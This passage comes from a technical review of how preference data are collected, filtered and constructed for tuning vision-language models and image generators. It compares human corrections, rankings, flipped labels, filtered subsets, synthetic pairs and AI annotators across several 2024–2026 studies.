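| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

VQAv2 training accounts for half of the overall fall in hallucinations, mainly by reducing counting errors. It did not reduce errors about objects or positions, so those improvements probably came from the corrections. The 34.8% reduction in Yu and colleagues' abstract is the relative fall for objects only, from 49 answers to 32. The extra weight on corrected pieces made little difference. With ordinary DPO, 84 answers contained a hallucination of some kind, compared with 81 for the full method.

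Helpfulness may have declined slightly. Scores from GPT-4 rose for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. Yu and colleagues consider the results comparable overall to Muffin's.

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings by also training on 2,200 rankings about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as the whole ranked set. This is the best evidence that corrections use annotators' work more efficiently, but the corrections were to Muffin's own answers, while the ranked answers came from a different model. When the team applied its data and method to another model, LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Corrections may therefore work best on the mistakes of the model being tuned. Having annotators both rank and correct the same Muffin answers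 would show how much the format contributed.

Later annotation schemes are more detailed. *ZINA* (2025) describes VisionHall, a dataset in which crowd workers marked hallucinated passages by type because labels in older datasets such as M-HalDetect were too coarse. With the template in *Beyond Seeing* (2026), the annotator tags false claims about objects, attributes and relationships, explains each one, scores its severity, and rewrites the answer. A developer could use the severity scores to treat a wrong jacket colour as less serious than an invented person. Annotators in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) saw captions and object locations alongside each image to help them check answers, although such aids cover only what somebody has already recorded.

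### How MM-RLHF collected 120,000 pairs

RLHF-V's corrections address hallucination, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) sought preferences for a much wider range of tasks in *MM-RLHF*, including mathematics, charts, video and safety. They started with more than 10 million questions from existing datasets. Of the questions about images, 84% were short, so they set a target of four long questions and five short ones for every multiple-choice question. They grouped the images into 100 clusters by similarity and sampled from each cluster. They kept questions with similar wording because "What is in this picture?" is a different task for every picture.

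This left 29,997 questions: 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images, 4,235 about video, and 1,999 about safety. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image and safety question, and three answered each video question.

More than 50 annotators, supported by eight experts, spent two months on the answers. They graded each answer's helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics on separate five-grade scales, and briefly gave their reasons. They then ranked all the answers to the question and explained the ranking. The guidelines didn't weight the three qualities, so annotators decided for themselves whether a helpful answer with a small error should rank above a dull but accurate one. Experts checked the work periodically and sent poor annotations back. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed.

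A long question took more than eight minutes on average according to the main text, or six according to the appendix. At those rates, the long image questions alone would have taken roughly 960 to 1,280 hours, which would cost about €14,000 to €19,000 at the €15 an hour that Mickus and colleagues paid.

Ranking four answers produces six pairs, so eight minutes of work comes to 80 seconds a pair, compared with 142 seconds in CapArena. But the pairs are not independent, because an annotator who misses an error in one answer may mislabel all three pairs that include that answer. The 120,000 pairs in MM-RLHF therefore contain less information than 120,000 separate comparisons would.

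AI annotators are far cheaper. *Re-Align* (2025) reports spending about $90 to build a preference set with GPT-4o mini, which would pay people to annotate about 40 of MM-RLHF's long questions at the same hourly wage. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) attributes the shift from human to AI feedback to annotation costs. Developers who still want human labels often reuse old ones. Chen and colleagues took the human-labeled part of their pool of seven preference sets, described in the first section, from RLHF-V, MM-RLHF, VisionArena and WildVision, all from early 2025 or before.

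### Breaking ties by writing new answers

Without ties, MM-RLHF's questions would yield about 167,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report 120,000, and ties probably account for much of the gap. Ties are common in text-only data too. *ResponseRank* (2025) examined annotations from MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and found that 26% were ties, which its training procedure ignored.

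MM-RLHF's annotators instead turned some ties into usable pairs. If several answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one as the preferred output. For example, one geometry question gave too little information to calculate the length it asked for, but two models tried anyway. An annotator can write that the question has no answer, which the available pairs might not have taught. If several answers were equally good, the annotator made a rejected output by adding a deliberate error, such as calling a yellow jacket green.

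When people write correct answers from scratch, they may write more briefly than GPT-4o or use different phrases, so a reward model can learn to favour human style as well as correct content. RLHF-V's corrections mostly avoid this because they keep the rest of the model's answer.

Deliberate errors keep the original style, but they may differ from the errors that models make. Mickus and colleagues found some evidence of a difference. They had people write 400 answers containing deliberate mistakes and translated these to make 1,600. Annotators disagreed about whether there was an error in about 22% of these answers, compared with 30% of random model answers. An AI judge, Gemma 3, also identified the type of error more accurately in the answers with deliberate mistakes (66%) than in those from any of the five models (46% to 57%). If MM-RLHF's inserted errors are similarly easy to notice, pairs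 containing them give a reward model little training on subtle mistakes.

The comparison is loose, because Mickus and colleagues had their writers compose whole answers with mistakes that could be discovered from the image. A simple classifier could often recognise the written answers from their wording alone, but it recognised some models' answers just as well. Mickus and colleagues conclude that written errors are a reasonable substitute when testing hallucination detectors. That doesn't establish that they work as well in training, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs contain an answer that an annotator wrote or altered. *HalLoc* (2025) produced 155,000 samples more cheaply by inserting errors automatically, many of them based on mistakes that vision-language models are known to make.

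### Whether written reasons improve a reward model

A ranking doesn't record why one answer won, so Zhang and colleagues also used the annotators' written reasons as training data. Their reward model writes a critique of an answer, then uses the critique to help score it. The annotators' notes were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add new judgements.

They tested four versions on 170 pairs set aside from the dataset. The stricter measure is the share of questions for which the model orders every pair correctly. The published percentages fit a total of 46 questions, with ten in each of four categories and six on safety.

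| Reward model | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct | Number out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 50% | 23 |
| Trained on short human reasons | 79% | 57% | 26 |
| Trained on expanded reasons | 85% | 67% | 31 |
| Human reasons supplied during the test | 93% | 87% | 40 |

The gain from short reasons is only three questions, and it may not exist. The score-only model's results in the five categories add up to 26 correct questions rather than 23, which would be a tie. Zhang and colleagues also say that training directly on the short notes brought no significant improvement.

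Expanded reasons look more useful, but the gain is still only five to eight questions. Nearly all of it came from long answers, where the number of questions ranked perfectly rose from four to ten out of ten. On short and multiple-choice questions, the model with expanded reasons did slightly worse than the one without reasons. This pattern is plausible, since a critique can identify a false detail in a long description but adds little when the whole answer is "B". But with ten questions in each category, much of the pattern could be due to chance.

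The 87% result shows how much a good critique can help, but a human reason can also reveal the verdict. If the reason is "invents a helmet", the model only has to turn that judgment into a low score. The gap between 67% and 87% may also partly reflect the training procedure, because the scoring part of the model trained on human reasons but relied on the model's own critiques, including the bad ones, in ordinary tests. Even with human reasons, the model fully ordered the answers to only one of the six safety questions.

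A later comparison by the same first author was less favourable to critiques. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same 200,000 or so pairs, with reasons written by GPT-4o. The score-only model reached 75.6% on VL-RewardBench and the critique model 62.8%. On Multimodal RewardBench, a broader test, they nearly tied at 64.5% and 63.9%, although the critique model was far ahead on safety and bias (78.5% compared with 42.9%). The paper attributes the critique model's weaker results to the quality of the AI-written reasons, and reports that human ones worked slightly better but are hard to collect at scale. The comparison therefore shows that poor reasons can do harm, but it doesn't settle the value of human ones.

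*BaseReward* also shows that a reward model can do well on MM-RLHF's test by giving only scores, without reasons. Its final model, built on a newer base model and trained on 2.8 million pairs, ordered every pair correctly for 80% of the questions. The newer base model reached up to 65% when trained only on text preferences, about the same as the original critique model, and 77% when trained on a mixture that included MM-RLHF's pairs. Human preferences about images therefore still seem to help on this test, but a better base model can make up for a lot of missing annotation.

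Annotators can also give reasons in a more structured form. Under the guidelines for *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators name the dimension on which one answer beats the other, such as relevance or coherence. This records why an answer won without using a second model to expand a brief note.

### What the pairs changed in the tuned models

Zhang and colleagues used MM-RLHF to tune three vision-language models. They trained on every pair of answers with different ranks and gave more weight to pairs that their reward model found easy to separate. If δ is the margin and β₀ the usual strength parameter in DPO, each pair gets

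β(δ) = β₀ [1 + w(1 − e^(−kδ))]

With the default of 0.5 for both w and k, a pair with no margin keeps the usual strength, and a pair with a margin of 4 gets 1.43 times that strength. In a smaller experiment with a fifth of the data, ordinary DPO also improved the model in general, so the results don't depend entirely on this weighting. The table shows selected results for the largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

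| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate in conversation | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average of six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Image descriptions with an invented object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MME-RealWorld, high-resolution images, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |
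| RealWorldQA, everyday scenes | 66.4% | 65.8% |

The largest gains were in conversation and safety, but both figures should be read with some caution. GPT-4o judged the conversations and had also written some of the answers in the training data, so it may have favoured answers in a style like its own. Two of the six safety tests came from VLGuard, which also supplied training examples. On the other four, the average rate of unsafe behaviour still fell by about half, from 25% to 12%.

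Hallucination hardly changed. The average score on MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4o also judged, rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed the same. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by about 5% in relative terms, while RLHF-V reduced a similar measure by 76% with 1,400 corrections. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two projects started from different models and RLHF-V also trained on VQAv2, but it suggests that ranking whole answers on several qualities is an inefficient way to remove false details.

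Tuning didn't help LLaVA-OneVision-7B with high-resolution images, where the relevant detail may occupy a tiny part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues explain that their dataset contains few such images because they selected for variety, not resolution. They also froze the part of the model that processes images during training. If that part doesn't pass on a small detail, preferences about the written answer may not restore it. InternVL2-1B, another of the three models, gained three points on the English version of MME-RealWorld but lost one on the Chinese version.

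Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could do without the human-labelled pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote up to eight answers to each question, and a reward model ranked them to form pairs for DPO. A better reward model helped a little, but the results remained far below those from the expert-labelled set. They concluded that small vision-language models can't yet improve broadly from their own answers.

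This experiment doesn't isolate the value of human labels, because the expert-labelled answers came from other models, most of them much larger. On hard multiple-choice questions, the small model sometimes gave the same wrong answer eight times, so no annotator could have found a correct one to prefer. A fair test would have experts rank the small model's own answers, or have the reward model rank the larger models' answers. Later work also weakens the conclusion. As described in the first section, Li and colleagues reduced hallucination in 2026 by training on a model's own outputs with labels from an automatic checker. Their result covers faults that a machine can verify, so it doesn't show that a model can improve this way at the open-ended conversations where MM-RLHF's human rankings helped most.

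## Experiments that change the preference data and hold the training method fixed

A developer can find out how much data quality limits a model by training two copies of it in the same way on different preference pairs. The studies in this section come close to this design, but several also changed the training settings, and most used reward models instead of people to judge the results.

### Reversing labels on purpose

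The simplest test is to corrupt the labels and change nothing else. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Pick-a-Pic and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), a small and now old image generator, with Diffusion-DPO. The table gives average scores from ImageReward, a reward model trained on the dataset of the same name. SD1.5 scored −0.15 before tuning.

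| Labels reversed | Training push left after cancellation | Diffusion-DPO | Share of its gain kept | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.34 |
| 30% | 40% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.31 |

The second column is a simple prediction. At the start of DPO, a reversed label pushes the model as hard as a correct one, but in the opposite direction, so reversing a fraction e of the labels leaves 1 − 2e of the original push. This holds even if some of the original labels were wrong, because a random flip turns those into correct ones. The measured gains fell somewhat faster than predicted. With 30% of the labels reversed, the model still kept about a third of its improvement. Zhang and colleagues stress that the score turned negative at that point, but zero has no special meaning on this scale. On SDXL, a larger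 generator from the same family, reversing 20% of the labels removed 47% of the gain.

These results are good evidence that random label errors do real harm. The same arithmetic suggests that if a fifth of a dataset's labels are random errors, correcting all of them would make the initial push about two thirds stronger.

Adaptive-DPO, the remedy in the last column, gives less weight to suspect pairs. A model tends to learn the patterns that most labels support before it learns the exceptions, so a label that the partly trained model contradicts may be wrong. For each pair, the method computes the model's margin ℓ, using both the current model and running averages of earlier versions. It then calculates

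u = (variance of ℓ across versions) × (1 − average of σ(ρℓ))

weight = 1 / (1 + ku)

where ρ and k are constants. The factor containing σ is close to 1 when the versions reject the recorded label. With k = 10, the setting for SD1.5, a pair with u = 0.1 has half the usual weight. Zhang and colleagues call the two factors "inter-annotator stability" and "intra-annotator confidence", but both describe versions of the model, not people. Because the formula multiplies them, a label that every version rejects by exactly the same amount has u = 0 and keeps its full weight, although it may well be wrong. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, the share of reversed labels did rise with u, so the measure works at least on random flips.

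On SD1.5, Adaptive-DPO did better with 30% of the labels reversed than plain DPO did with none reversed. However, plain DPO was a weak baseline for this generator. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning images also scored 0.31. The gap was much smaller on SDXL with the original labels, where Adaptive-DPO scored 0.95 and plain DPO scored 0.87.

Adaptive-DPO changes the loss, so a relabeling experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of the data. It relabeled each pair by majority vote among four automatic scorers and the original human label. With the new labels, plain DPO's score on SD1.5 rose from 0.16 to 0.32. But the human label affects the result only when the scorers split two against two, so the new labels mostly reflect the scorers' preferences. The same four scorers were also used to evaluate the tuned models.

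Both remedies also suppress unusual tastes. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people a pair of images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and 18 preferred the image that the original user had rejected. The other seven agreed with the user, so the user's choice was probably not a slip. Suppose 72% of the labels on similar pairs favour one style and 28% the other. Plain DPO's loss is lowest when the model predicts a 72% preference for the majority's style. If Adaptive-DPO halves the weight of the minority's labels, the best prediction rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.14) = 84%, even before the method's other adjustments. The tuned generator would then favour the majority's style more strongly than people do. A developer who wants one model for the average user may accept this. The evaluation could not measure how much worse the model serves people with other tastes,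 because it relied on three models of pooled preferences and a general aesthetic score.

### Choosing 5,000 pairs from 850,000

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, discarded more than 99% of Pick-a-Pic and trained on the rest. Their filter, FiFA, gives each pair the score

importance = |r(x, w) − r(x, l)| + αQ(x) + γ log d(x)

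Here r is PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the first term is the size of the predicted margin. Q(x) is GPT-3.5's rating of the prompt, which is lower for typos and trivial requests and zero for sexual or similarly unsafe content. The distance d(x) measures how much the prompt differs in meaning from its near neighbours in the dataset. Yang and colleagues set α and γ to 0.5 and kept the highest-scoring pairs, up to five per prompt, relaxing that limit if too few pairs remained.

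Selecting on margin alone lowered the average prompt rating from 6.8 to 5.7 and reduced the variety of words in the prompts, which is why the score includes the other two terms. The formula ignores the margin's sign, so FiFA can keep a pair even when PickScore strongly contradicts the human label, and it does not correct the label. This is probably rare, because PickScore was trained on the same labels.

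Yang and colleagues tuned SDXL on about 5,000 pairs selected with FiFA and compared it with a version that other developers had tuned on all 850,000. Three annotators judged the images for each of 400 prompts, preferring the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the full-data version 37.0%. Even if the three annotators always agreed, making their 1,200 votes equivalent to 400 independent ones, the gap would be almost four standard errors. Training took 18 GPU-hours with FiFA and an estimated 1,760 with all the data.

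#### What else differed

The two versions of SDXL differed in more than their data. The FiFA version trained for 100 steps on batches of 128 pairs, or 12,800 pairs counting repeats, while the other trained for 1,000 steps. The saving in GPU-hours comes from this shorter training, and a developer could train just as briefly on 5,000 random pairs. The estimate of 1,760 hours was extrapolated from the first 20 steps. For SD1.5, the learning rate was ten times as high with FiFA as with the full dataset.

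A comparison with equally small sets helps rule out these explanations. On SD1.5, 5,000 pairs chosen by FiFA gave a higher PickScore than the same number chosen at random or by standard methods for shrinking datasets. Pairs with small margins gave the worst results. The choice of pairs therefore matters, at least as measured by PickScore, which FiFA also used to choose the pairs.

Results on a second dataset, HPD v2, show how much this overlap can matter. For this dataset, FiFA used the HPSv2 reward model as its selector. The table gives SDXL's scores on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts.

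| Training pairs | Selector | PickScore | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.71 to 22.76 | 27.63 |
| All of Pick-a-Pic | – | 23.10 | 28.09 |
| 5,000 from Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | 23.17 | 28.18 |
| All of HPD v2 | – | 22.80 | 27.81 |
| 5,000 from HPD v2 | HPSv2 | 22.75 | 28.19 |

Training on the 5,000 pairs that HPSv2 selected raised the HPSv2 score by 0.56 but left PickScore unchanged. A developer who saw only the HPSv2 score would report a clear success. Training on the pairs that PickScore selected improved both scores, which is more reassuring.

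The two Pick-a-Pic versions of SDXL are also nearly tied in the table. Their PickScores differ by 0.07, while two measurements of the untuned model differ by 0.05. But people clearly preferred the FiFA version's images. Circular scoring can't explain that preference, so the human comparison is the strongest evidence for FiFA. However, it can't separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of shorter training.

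#### How a selector passes on its errors

A filter can add a bias to a dataset even if every label it keeps is correct. Suppose each pair has one vivid image and one muted image, and each kind is better in half of the pairs, always by 1 point. If a reward model wrongly adds 1 point to vivid images, it predicts a margin of 2 when the vivid image is better and 0 when the muted image is better. A filter that keeps only margins above 1.5 removes every pair in which the muted image won. Colour was unrelated to preference in the original labels, but the vivid image wins every pair in the filtered set.

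FiFA's results also don't show that 5,000 human labels are enough. It selects clear pairs using PickScore, which learned to recognise them from the whole of Pick-a-Pic, so the selection depends on hundreds of thousands of human choices. FiFA reduces the training needed, but the large dataset still has to be collected.

Yang and colleagues link their preference for large margins to G-optimal design, but their theorem treats each label as a noisy measurement of the margin. Real labels record only which image won, so they add little information when the winner is obvious. Clear pairs more likely help because their labels are more reliable.

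#### Larger subsets and harmful images

Performance on SD1.5 fell when FiFA kept more than 5,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the less informative pairs in a larger subset, and warn that the best size will depend on the dataset. It may also depend on training length. With their usual 1,000 steps and batches of 128, training uses each pair about 26 times in a subset of 5,000, but fewer than three times in a subset of 50,000.

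Compared with the untuned model, training on all of Pick-a-Pic also raised the share of harmful images by at least 30% for each of three prompts, such as "a woman standing", while FiFA lowered it. Three of the researchers labelled 200 images for each prompt, counting nudity and other vulgar content as harmful. Accurate labels would not have prevented the increase, because a user who asks for sexual images may choose carefully between two of them, and training on that choice still moves the generator towards sexual content. The prompt rating probably accounts for much of FiFA's advantage, though FiFA's shorter training also gave the model less exposure to such pairs.

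### Requiring several measures to agree

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) filters Pick-a-Pic with three measures instead of one reward model. An aesthetic score rates how an image looks, while CLIP and VQAScore rate how well it matches the prompt. Nearly half of the winning images had a lower aesthetic score than the losing image in their pair, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score. More than 70% scored lower on at least one of these two measures.

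The paper treats such pairs as inconsistent preferences, but the figures may reflect flaws in the measures more than in the labels. If an aesthetic score were unrelated to people's choices, winners would have the lower score half the time, which is close to what the paper found. With two such measures, unrelated to each other, 75% of winners would score lower on at least one.

A reward model trained on the filtered pairs ranked a generator's new outputs during tuning. Only the reward model's training data changed between runs. GenEval in the table checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

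| Pairs used for the reward model | Number | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD1.5 before tuning) | – | 5.47 | 42.6 | 20.56 |
| All pairs with a winner | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Winner at least equal on all measures | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| Winner may look up to 0.5 points worse | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Winner may look up to 1 point worse | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

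The unfiltered data raised PickScore by 0.93 points, compared with 1.13 for the best filter. Filtering had a larger effect on which qualities improved. The strictest filter produced the best-looking images but barely improved how well they matched the prompt, and its reward model tracked the aesthetic score far more closely than the CLIP score.

Like HPSv3's vote threshold, the strictest filter removes pairs that involve a trade-off. It drops every pair in which the winning image matched the prompt better but looked worse. A looser filter, which lets the winner look slightly worse, keeps some of these pairs, and this may be why it worked better. None of the filters keeps pairs with the opposite trade-off, in which the winner looked better but matched the prompt less well. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines how much beauty and accuracy count, which people's choices would otherwise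 have determined.

### Easy and hard pairs for vision-language models

FiFA favours pairs with a clear winner, but *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models learn too much from such pairs. Its experiments used BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from a model with a degraded view of the image or from a language model told to insert errors. Many of these errors are obvious. Training LLaVA-v1.5-7B on these pairs with ordinary DPO reduced the share of its answers containing hallucinations only from 36.4% to 35.7% on AMBER, a test of image descriptions. It also lowered the model's accuracy on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, from 66.1% to 57.8%.

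DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is from two gaps between the preferred and rejected answers. One is the difference in how well CLIP thinks they match the image, and the other is the difference in the probability that LLaVA gives them. It converts each gap to a scale from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average, and adds 1 to obtain a multiplier b between 1 and 2. The loss is

DA-DPO loss = −log σ(b × margin)

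where the margin is the usual one from DPO. Each pair changes its margin in proportion to b × σ(−b × margin). At a margin of 0, the easiest pair therefore pushes the model twice as hard as the hardest one. Above a margin of 0.88 it pushes less hard, and at a margin of 2 its push is less than a third as strong. The model learns easy pairs quickly and then mostly leaves them alone.

MM-RLHF also raised DPO's strength parameter for pairs with large margins, but described this as giving clear pairs more weight. Each description is accurate for one part of training.

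With DA-DPO, LLaVA-v1.5-7B hallucinated in 28.0% of AMBER answers and scored 64.8% on SEED-Bench, close to its original accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also found fewer AMBER hallucinations than with ordinary DPO when they used 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. However, b averages about 1.5, so the method also strengthens the pull towards the starting model across the whole dataset, which alone could protect general abilities. Comparing DA-DPO with ordinary DPO at 1.5 times the usual strength for every pair would show how much the difficulty estimates add.

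In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept ordinary DPO and changed only the preference pairs. They divided the data into four equal groups by gap and trained a model on each. The table shows the share of image descriptions that included an invented object, which was 54.7% before tuning.

| Gap between the two answers | Grouped by CLIP's estimate | Grouped by LLaVA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 41.3% | 46.7% |
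| Second quarter | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Largest quarter | 52.7% | 46.3% |

When pairs were ranked by CLIP's estimate of difficulty, the easiest quarter was almost useless and the hardest quarter was the most useful, the opposite of FiFA's result. Ranking them by LLaVA's estimate showed no such trend, and the hardest quarter gave the worst result on AMBER. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the hardest group includes pairs whose rejected answer was correct. Simply removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs brought no consistent benefit and lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench below that of ordinary DPO.

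FiFA and DA-DPO may favour different pairs because their datasets are labelled differently. In Pick-a-Pic, a small margin often means that people could reasonably have chosen either image. In BPO, a program was used to make one of the answers worse, so the label is usually right even when the error is subtle. As the theory predicts, close comparisons are more useful when their labels remain reliable. The datasets also involve different kinds of model, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as training one model on human choices and constructed pairs with the same range of margins.

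### Ranked answers and corrupted answers

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared ranked pairs with pairs constructed by corrupting good answers. It tuned LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on several sets of 5,000 pairs. For the ranked set, GPT-4V judged answers from different models. The corrupted sets paired good answers with rejected versions in which GPT-4 had inserted plausible hallucinations. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

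| Training pairs | Freedom from hallucination | Helpfulness in conversation | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| Ranked answers | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| Good answers and corrupted copies | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 |
| The same, with prompts from earlier training | 2.96 | 86.6 | 41.5 |
| The same prompts, answers from GPT-4V only | 3.02 | 86.8 | 40.1 |
| The same prompts, answers from LLaVA only | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 |
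| Human corrections from RLHF-V | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 |

Corrupted answers did at least as well as ranked ones on hallucination, except for a trivial difference in one set, and better in conversation, but they lowered the model's knowledge and reasoning scores by two to six points. Good answers from GPT-4V were not clearly better than those from a LLaVA model weaker than the one being trained. This suggests that a pair's value depends more on how the two answers differ than on where the preferred answer came from. RLHF-V's human corrections reduced hallucination the most but made the model much less helpful in conversation, which supports a hint of the same loss in RLHF-V's own results.

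Training on more pairs amplified a dataset's strengths and weaknesses. Using all 80,000 ranked pairs instead of 5,000 raised the conversation score from 83.1 to 90.6 but lowered accuracy from 86.3 to 81.8 on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image.

Constructed pairs also contain a shortcut that can go unnoticed in DPO's benchmark scores. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on RLHF-V, where an edited answer beats the original, and on POVID, where the original beats an edited copy. The POVID model was right on 99% of new POVID pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs. The RLHF-V model was right on 86% of RLHF-V pairs and 12% of POVID pairs. Scores so far below 50% suggest that each model had learned to judge answers by whether they had been edited, a rule that picks the wrong answer in the other dataset. Reinforcement learning with the POVID reward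 model was unstable, although DPO on the same pairs worked.

Developers have continued to construct pairs since then, as BPO's role in the 2026 experiments shows. The reward-model results are a reason to test a model trained on any such dataset on pairs made in a different way, because a high score on held-out pairs from the same procedure may only show that the model can spot the edit.

### Pairs without human comparisons

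For image generators, the equivalent of a corrupted answer is a damaged picture. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) started with professional photographs. A program located the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older generator repainted that area, usually less convincingly. The researchers labeled the photograph as preferred and the repainted version as rejected, then selected the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

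A warm-up stage taught the generator to rank photographs above its own images, and Diffusion-DPO then trained it on the 512 pairs. The table gives results for SD1.5. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| The 512 pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
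| Warm-up only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Warm-up and the 512 pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Same two stages with popular AI-generated images | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The full procedure matched or beat training on 851,000 human choices, but the 512 pairs alone did not. They produced most of the gain in DeQA but only a tenth of the gain in HPSv3. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO therefore tests both the training method and the data. HPSv3 scores may also be biased towards this procedure, because the photographs came from HPDv3, the dataset used to train that reward model. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred images from the newer SD 3.5 Medium trained with the full procedure over images from the baselines.

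Replacing the real photographs with popular images from Civitai, a site for sharing AI-generated pictures, improved results on all three measures. Rejected images generated from scratch from the photographs' captions worked about as well as carefully repainted ones. The quality of the preferred images seems to matter more than exactly how the rejected ones are made.

Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, avoid making a second image at all. They take one image with its correct caption and have a language model write a false caption. For a picture of a red cup to the left of an open book, the false caption might put the cup on the right. Their version of DPO has the loss

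−log σ( β log [π(y|c) / π₀(y|c)] − β log [π(y|c′) / π₀(y|c′)] )

where y is the image, c the correct caption and c′ the false one. Since both sides contain the same image, the pair says nothing about whether one picture looks better than another.

As with Diffusion-DPO, the loss can fall just because the generator gets worse at the rejected side, in this case producing the image from the false caption. Xian and colleagues found that image quality declined after several steps and had to limit the influence of false captions to prevent this.

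They first fine-tuned SD1.5 on a million AI-generated images with captions. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward scored the fine-tuned generator's image above the original's 72.8% of the time. Adding caption pairs raised this to 82.6%. Ordinary DPO reached only 68.6%, but its pairs were also synthetic, since SD1.5 had made the rejected images from the false captions. This part of the study therefore shows that false captions work better than images made from them, but it doesn't compare either with human labels.

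In a second comparison, the caption method was trained on false captions and Pick-a-Pic's winning images. Users had picked those images over others, so the method still benefited from human comparisons. It did better than published results for human-labelled DPO on three of four automatic scores. A variant based on another loss, KTO, beat its human-labelled counterpart on two scores and lost on two. Plain fine-tuning on the winning images beat both caption methods on the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores.

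False captions about spatial layout were the least useful kind. Leaving them out improved three of four scores for the KTO variant and gave mixed results for the DPO variant. Xian and colleagues suspect that "left" and "right" are often ambiguous because captions rarely specify a viewpoint. Misplaced objects, like the cup beside the book, may therefore remain hard to correct with automatically written captions.

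The 512 photograph pairs also depended on earlier human judgements. They were selected using PickScore, as in FiFA, and people had already curated the photographs. The Civitai images were included in the experiment because of people's reactions to them on the site.

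## Studies that compare AI annotators with people

Several filters in the previous section used a model's scores to decide which human labels to keep. An AI annotator, usually a general-purpose vision-language model, instead produces the label itself from the request and the outputs.

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes three common formats for AI judging, in which the model scores one answer from 1 to 5, chooses between two answers, or ranks a batch. The model gets a written rubric instead of the training that hired annotators receive. The rubric in *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), for instance, reserves the middle score for clips with mixed performance, so the model can't use that score to express doubt. *WorldJen* (2026) asks ten questions about each quality of a video and requires a score and a short justification for each question.

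*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI annotator to build a preference set from robot videos. GPT-4o scored each video from 1 to 6 on physical realism, the plausibility of the robot's movement, task completion, and visual quality. A program then found more than 235,000 pairs of videos whose scores differed a lot on one quality and little on the other three. Each pair was labelled with the quality a model should learn from it. Peng and colleagues trained a small reward model on the pairs because calling a large model for every video during tuning would have been expensive.

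The annotation format affects an AI annotator's accuracy. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash picked the image that people preferred in 70.8% of pairs when it saw both images, but in 36.6% when it scored them one at a time. A second figure for separate scoring, 62.1%, presumably leaves out pairs with equal scores. Narrow questions are easier. For *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a person answered 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 generated images, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time.

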